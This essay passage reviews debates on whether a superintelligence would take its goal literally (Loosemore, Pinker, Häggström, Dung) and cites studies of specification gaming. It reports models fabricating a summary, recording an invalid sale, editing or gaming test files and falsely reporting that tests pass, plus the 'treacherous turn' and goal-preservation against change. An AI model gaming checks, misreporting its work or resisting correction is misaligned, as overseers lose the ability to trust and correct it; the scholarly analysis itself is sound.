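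Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously, expect AI to keep getting better quickly, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. A sceptic who cites their results has a much better argument than one who cites the bald linesman, because a takeover might depend on the ability to do open-ended research. But the argument may not hold for long. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and both groups plan to repeat their tests on newer models.

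## Would a superintelligence know better than to take its goal literally?

An AI could have all the competence that the football camera lacked and still do terrible harm by pursuing a badly stated goal to the letter. Richard Loosemore thinks a superintelligence would not do this, and his reason has nothing to do with kindness. Loosemore starts from what such a machine would know about itself:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague at the edges, its knowledge goes out of date, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short when resources run out.
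2. In the doomsday stories, it reasons from "make humans happy" to a dopamine drip for everyone, and its programmers tell it that this conclusion is a mistake.
3. It goes ahead anyway, so it treats its conclusion as beyond doubt.
4. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible has a contradiction at the heart of its design.
5. No coherent superintelligence could tolerate such a contradiction, so the stories are not credible.

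Loosemore calls this treatment of a conclusion as beyond doubt the doctrine of logical infallibility. He thinks writers on AI risk rely on it because they picture one kind of machine, which stores its knowledge as statements with clear meanings and draws conclusions by fixed rules. A separate component holds the machine's goals and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small units keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The goals would be spread through the system like everything else, so one badly worded line could not ruin it. By his count, about seven billion working general intelligences of this kind existed in 2014, all of them people, and none of the logical kind.

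If somebody did build the logical kind, Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm system, putting the code that checks its plans against the programmers' intentions in as secure a place as possible. In the conference paper, he predicts that the machine would make itself safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version for an online forum, he expects only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer". The caution is sensible, because a machine that repairs itself needs a standard for what counts as a repair. If that standard is the goal it already has, it may just get better at pursuing that goal.

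Eliezer Yudkowsky had already considered such checking code and called it an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. He is right if the check is a strict rule that the machine must ask first. But Yudkowsky's warning is about a machine that treats satisfaction as a quantity to maximize, and nothing in that goal requires the machine to ask before it rewires anyone.

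In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Steven Pinker rejects the same stories. He calls them "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders of misunderstanding. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it.

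But in the same essay Pinker dismisses the fear that AI would want to dominate us, because goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine smart enough to interpret our intentions need not want to fulfil them. Pinker could answer that understanding us would be enough if the machine's goal were to do what we ask, but the engineers would first have to succeed in giving it that goal.

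Häggström made a similar point after debating Pinker in Brussels in 2017. According to Häggström, Pinker asked why anyone would program a machine with bad goals, and failed to appreciate how extremely difficult it is to avoid doing so. They were discussing bad goals in general, not literal readings of good ones.

### Doubting one's reasoning and doubting one's goal

When Loosemore posted his paper online, some readers objected that he had misdescribed the danger. A machine can be humble about its reasoning and still have no doubts about its goal, because a goal isn't a belief and can't be false. Suppose programmers want people to be happy and write code that tells a machine to bring everyone's brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded pattern. When they see the result, they protest that it isn't true happiness. The machine can believe them and conclude that they made a mistake, but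 it has learned nothing new about brain chemistry, so it has no reason to change its plan. Similarly, people know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they still use contraception.

If the readers are right, a machine could understand that its makers meant something else and still take its goal literally without contradicting itself, however alarming that would be.

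Loosemore answered that he had only meant to label a kind of behaviour. He imagined a gardening AI with the goal of picking strawberries, whose planning system produces a plan to use a flamethrower. The AI knows that this will reduce the strawberries to charcoal, and it hears protests from the kitchen. If it goes ahead anyway, it acts as though its planner were always right. He added that a machine so badly designed would make such mistakes throughout its development and would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

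The example helps his critics more than it helps him. Burning the strawberries defeats the AI's own goal, so any competent planner would drop the idea, whereas the dopamine drip achieves the goal as written. His point about development has the same problem, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal may do very well as long as the literal and intended readings require the same actions. A machine whose goal was a certain brain chemistry and one whose goal was people's happiness might both begin by curing depression.

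Loosemore's better objection concerns design. His critics assumed that the AI would store its goal separately from its knowledge of human wishes. If the same parts of the system held both, learning what people meant would change what the machine was trying to do. Writers on AI risk usually distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only as steps towards something else. Loosemore thought this distinction rather artificial and saw no need to shield any goal from evidence. He also complained that the stories are about engineers who did their best, so nobody should assume that they left out an obvious safeguard. This is reasonable, but engineers who do their best can still miss a failure that nobody has thought of.

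### Häggström's answer

Häggström's fullest defence of the idea that a superintelligence would keep its goal is his 2021 paper answering a claim about ethics by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. He does not mention Loosemore in that paper.

Müller and Cannon wrote that anyone who denies that a generally intelligent machine would drop a foolish goal must hold at least one of four things: that the machine can't reflect on its goals, that it wouldn't, that it would never revise them, or that it would revise them without acting on the change. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would not be a superintelligence. He also thinks it would act on a revised goal, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would hardly ever revise that goal.

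Häggström's example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only measure of "better" is the number of paperclips, and it will usually find that keeping its current goal leads to more of them than switching would. The same reasoning works for almost any final goal, so Häggström counts goal integrity, the avoidance of changes to one's final goal, among the instrumental goals that nearly every sufficiently intelligent AI would have.

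He also describes a case in which the AI would change its goal. A stronger AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. In the table, the 10¹⁷ is Häggström's figure and those for the undisturbed AI are invented.

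| Situation | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 10²⁰ | 10⁹ | Keeps its goal |
| A stronger AI threatens it | About 0 | 10¹⁷ | Switches |

The heap is only a thousandth of what the AI could have made if left alone, but it no longer has that option. If it suspected a bluff, it might do better to refuse. Let *p* be the probability that the stronger AI would carry out its threat, and suppose that a bluff would leave the paperclip maximizer free to make its 10²⁰ paperclips. Refusing then yields (1 − *p*) × 10²⁰ paperclips on average, which is less than 10¹⁷ only if *p* is above 99.9%. Häggström adds that the example works under both classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory intended partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

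Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explore other such reasons in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AI might change its own goal to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. In *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, Häggström (2020) quotes the published abstract, according to which none of this weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

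These exceptions do little to support the argument from sufficient common sense. The paperclip maximizer gives in to superior power without being persuaded that paperclips are a silly thing to want. The stronger AI can also read the maximizer's source code to check whether it has really changed. Programmers who can't do that might be fooled by a pretence. In 2015, Häggström discussed the danger that Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with unfriendly goals behaves well while people could still stop it and pursues those goals once they can't. If this is possible, Pinker's trust in testing is misplaced, since such a machine would pass the tests.

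The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch to that". This follows from the definition of a final goal, so we can use it to describe a machine that changes its mind, but not to judge whether we are likely to build one. Häggström concedes later in the paper that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

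Häggström makes a related point about an AI whose only goal is to win at Go. Müller and Cannon had asked why such an AI should be able to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". Häggström replies that the AI could consider this but would conclude that it is false. For this AI, negative utility means fewer wins at Go. If everything else is equal, the number of wins stays the same, so killing all humans has zero utility. The AI could still agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments or leave the world with less pleasure, but it has no reason to care about either.

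By this reasoning, what Loosemore's nanny would do depends on its final goal. If the goal is a certain brain chemistry, the programmers' protests don't make the drip any less attractive. If the goal is to do what the programmers mean, the protests show that the drip would not achieve it. Goal integrity would then help us, because the machine would resist changes to that goal. Häggström and Loosemore could agree about both machines, but they would still disagree about which one engineers are likely to build and whether a well-designed AI would have a fixed final goal at all.

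### Are final goals really fixed?

Häggström himself has doubts about this. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he examined the theory behind his argument. The theory combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that nearly all final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, such as self-preservation. He found several objections to it, all "far from conclusive", including that human motivations are messy.

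In 2021 Häggström suggested that people try out different life goals and let others influence them because they lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. On this view, our flexibility is a sign of confusion rather than of greater intelligence. That may be right, but Loosemore could reply that the seven billion people he counts as working examples of general intelligence do not seem to have the fixed final goals that the theory assumes.

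Another doubt comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Suppose that such truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. A superintelligence would then give up paperclips for something better. Häggström calls this combination of assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

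The Tall Order would not vindicate Loosemore either, because doing what is right can differ from doing what we meant. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a world in which morality requires maximizing pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence would have moral reasons to replace us with matter better suited to it. This would be worse for us than the dopamine drip, and it would not result from a misunderstanding.

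Stuart Armstrong suggested a possible middle ground to Häggström, in which an AI's goal might drift over time and settle at one of a limited number of end points. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal can be an end point, while the Tall Order implies that there is only one. With an intermediate number, designers would have to start the AI close enough to a good end point, but would not have to get the goal exactly right. This is perhaps the most charitable reading of Loosemore's hope that a flawed machine would correct itself.

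The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, doubts that moral realism would protect us much, even combined with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, so its truth wouldn't prevent a machine from announcing that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. Internalists would deny only that the machine had sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

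Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent would tend to pick up moral sensitivity along the way. Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it, and that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers while its only goal was to make paperclips. This reply works well against Müller and Cannon but less well against Railton, because being *responsive* to moral considerations may already include caring about them.

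Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward its developers define. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

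### When the score and the request conflict

Today's language models are a partial test of whether understanding a request is enough to make a system honour it. They are neural networks, which Loosemore considered closer to his swarm systems than to logic engines.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users did not want. In one, the model must complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The model has information that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read the checking program and invented a summary. In another setting, a sales agent that is short of its quota can make up the difference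 by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested gamed the scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models to see how reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks affected gaming. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Giving models more time to reason also raised the rate slightly on average, although it lowered the rate for every model in at least one setting. If better reasoning reliably led models to do what people meant, both changes should have lowered the rate.

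Explicit instructions not to exploit the loophole reduced gaming substantially but did not end it. Some of the gaming may therefore have come from uncertainty about what users would accept. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, stronger models generally cheated more.

Newer models differ greatly from one another. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave five models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. They ran each model 120 times and told it not to modify the test file. Three models cheated in 264 of their 360 runs, or 73%. GPT-5.6 never edited the test file but changed its program to pass the faulty test, in one case by dropping a rule that the specification required, and then reported that "all five tests pass". Qwen edited the test file in 18 runs and described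 the edit as fixing a bug.

In 72 of the 264 cheating episodes, the agents clearly explained the conflict to the user, so they had evidently understood it, though telling the user also makes the cheating less serious. The other 192 are harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't mention a conflict may have missed it or may have chosen to keep quiet. Qwen's edits are better evidence that understanding an instruction is not enough to make an agent follow it, since an instruction not to modify a file is hard to misunderstand.

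The other two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not cheat once in their 240 episodes and pointed out the faulty test in all but two. Loosemore's checking code ought to work this way, with the machine detecting a conflict in its instructions and reporting it to the people who gave them. By design, the score conflicted with the request in all these experiments, which rarely happens with ordinary requests. A chatbot asked to help cheer up a friend will suggest a visit rather than a dopamine drip. Loosemore and Pinker were right to expect that capable machines would usually know what we mean.

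Their conclusion needs more than understanding, however. If understanding were enough, capable models from different companies should have behaved similarly on the same simple tasks, but some cheated most of the time and others never did. The difference probably lies in how the companies trained them. Loosemore could say that training a model to maximize an explicit score creates the single point of failure he warned about, and that his prediction of self-repair was about AGI. He could fairly claim the two Claude models as examples of good design. But engineers have to achieve good design, and he had predicted that even the worst-designed logical AI would make itself safe.
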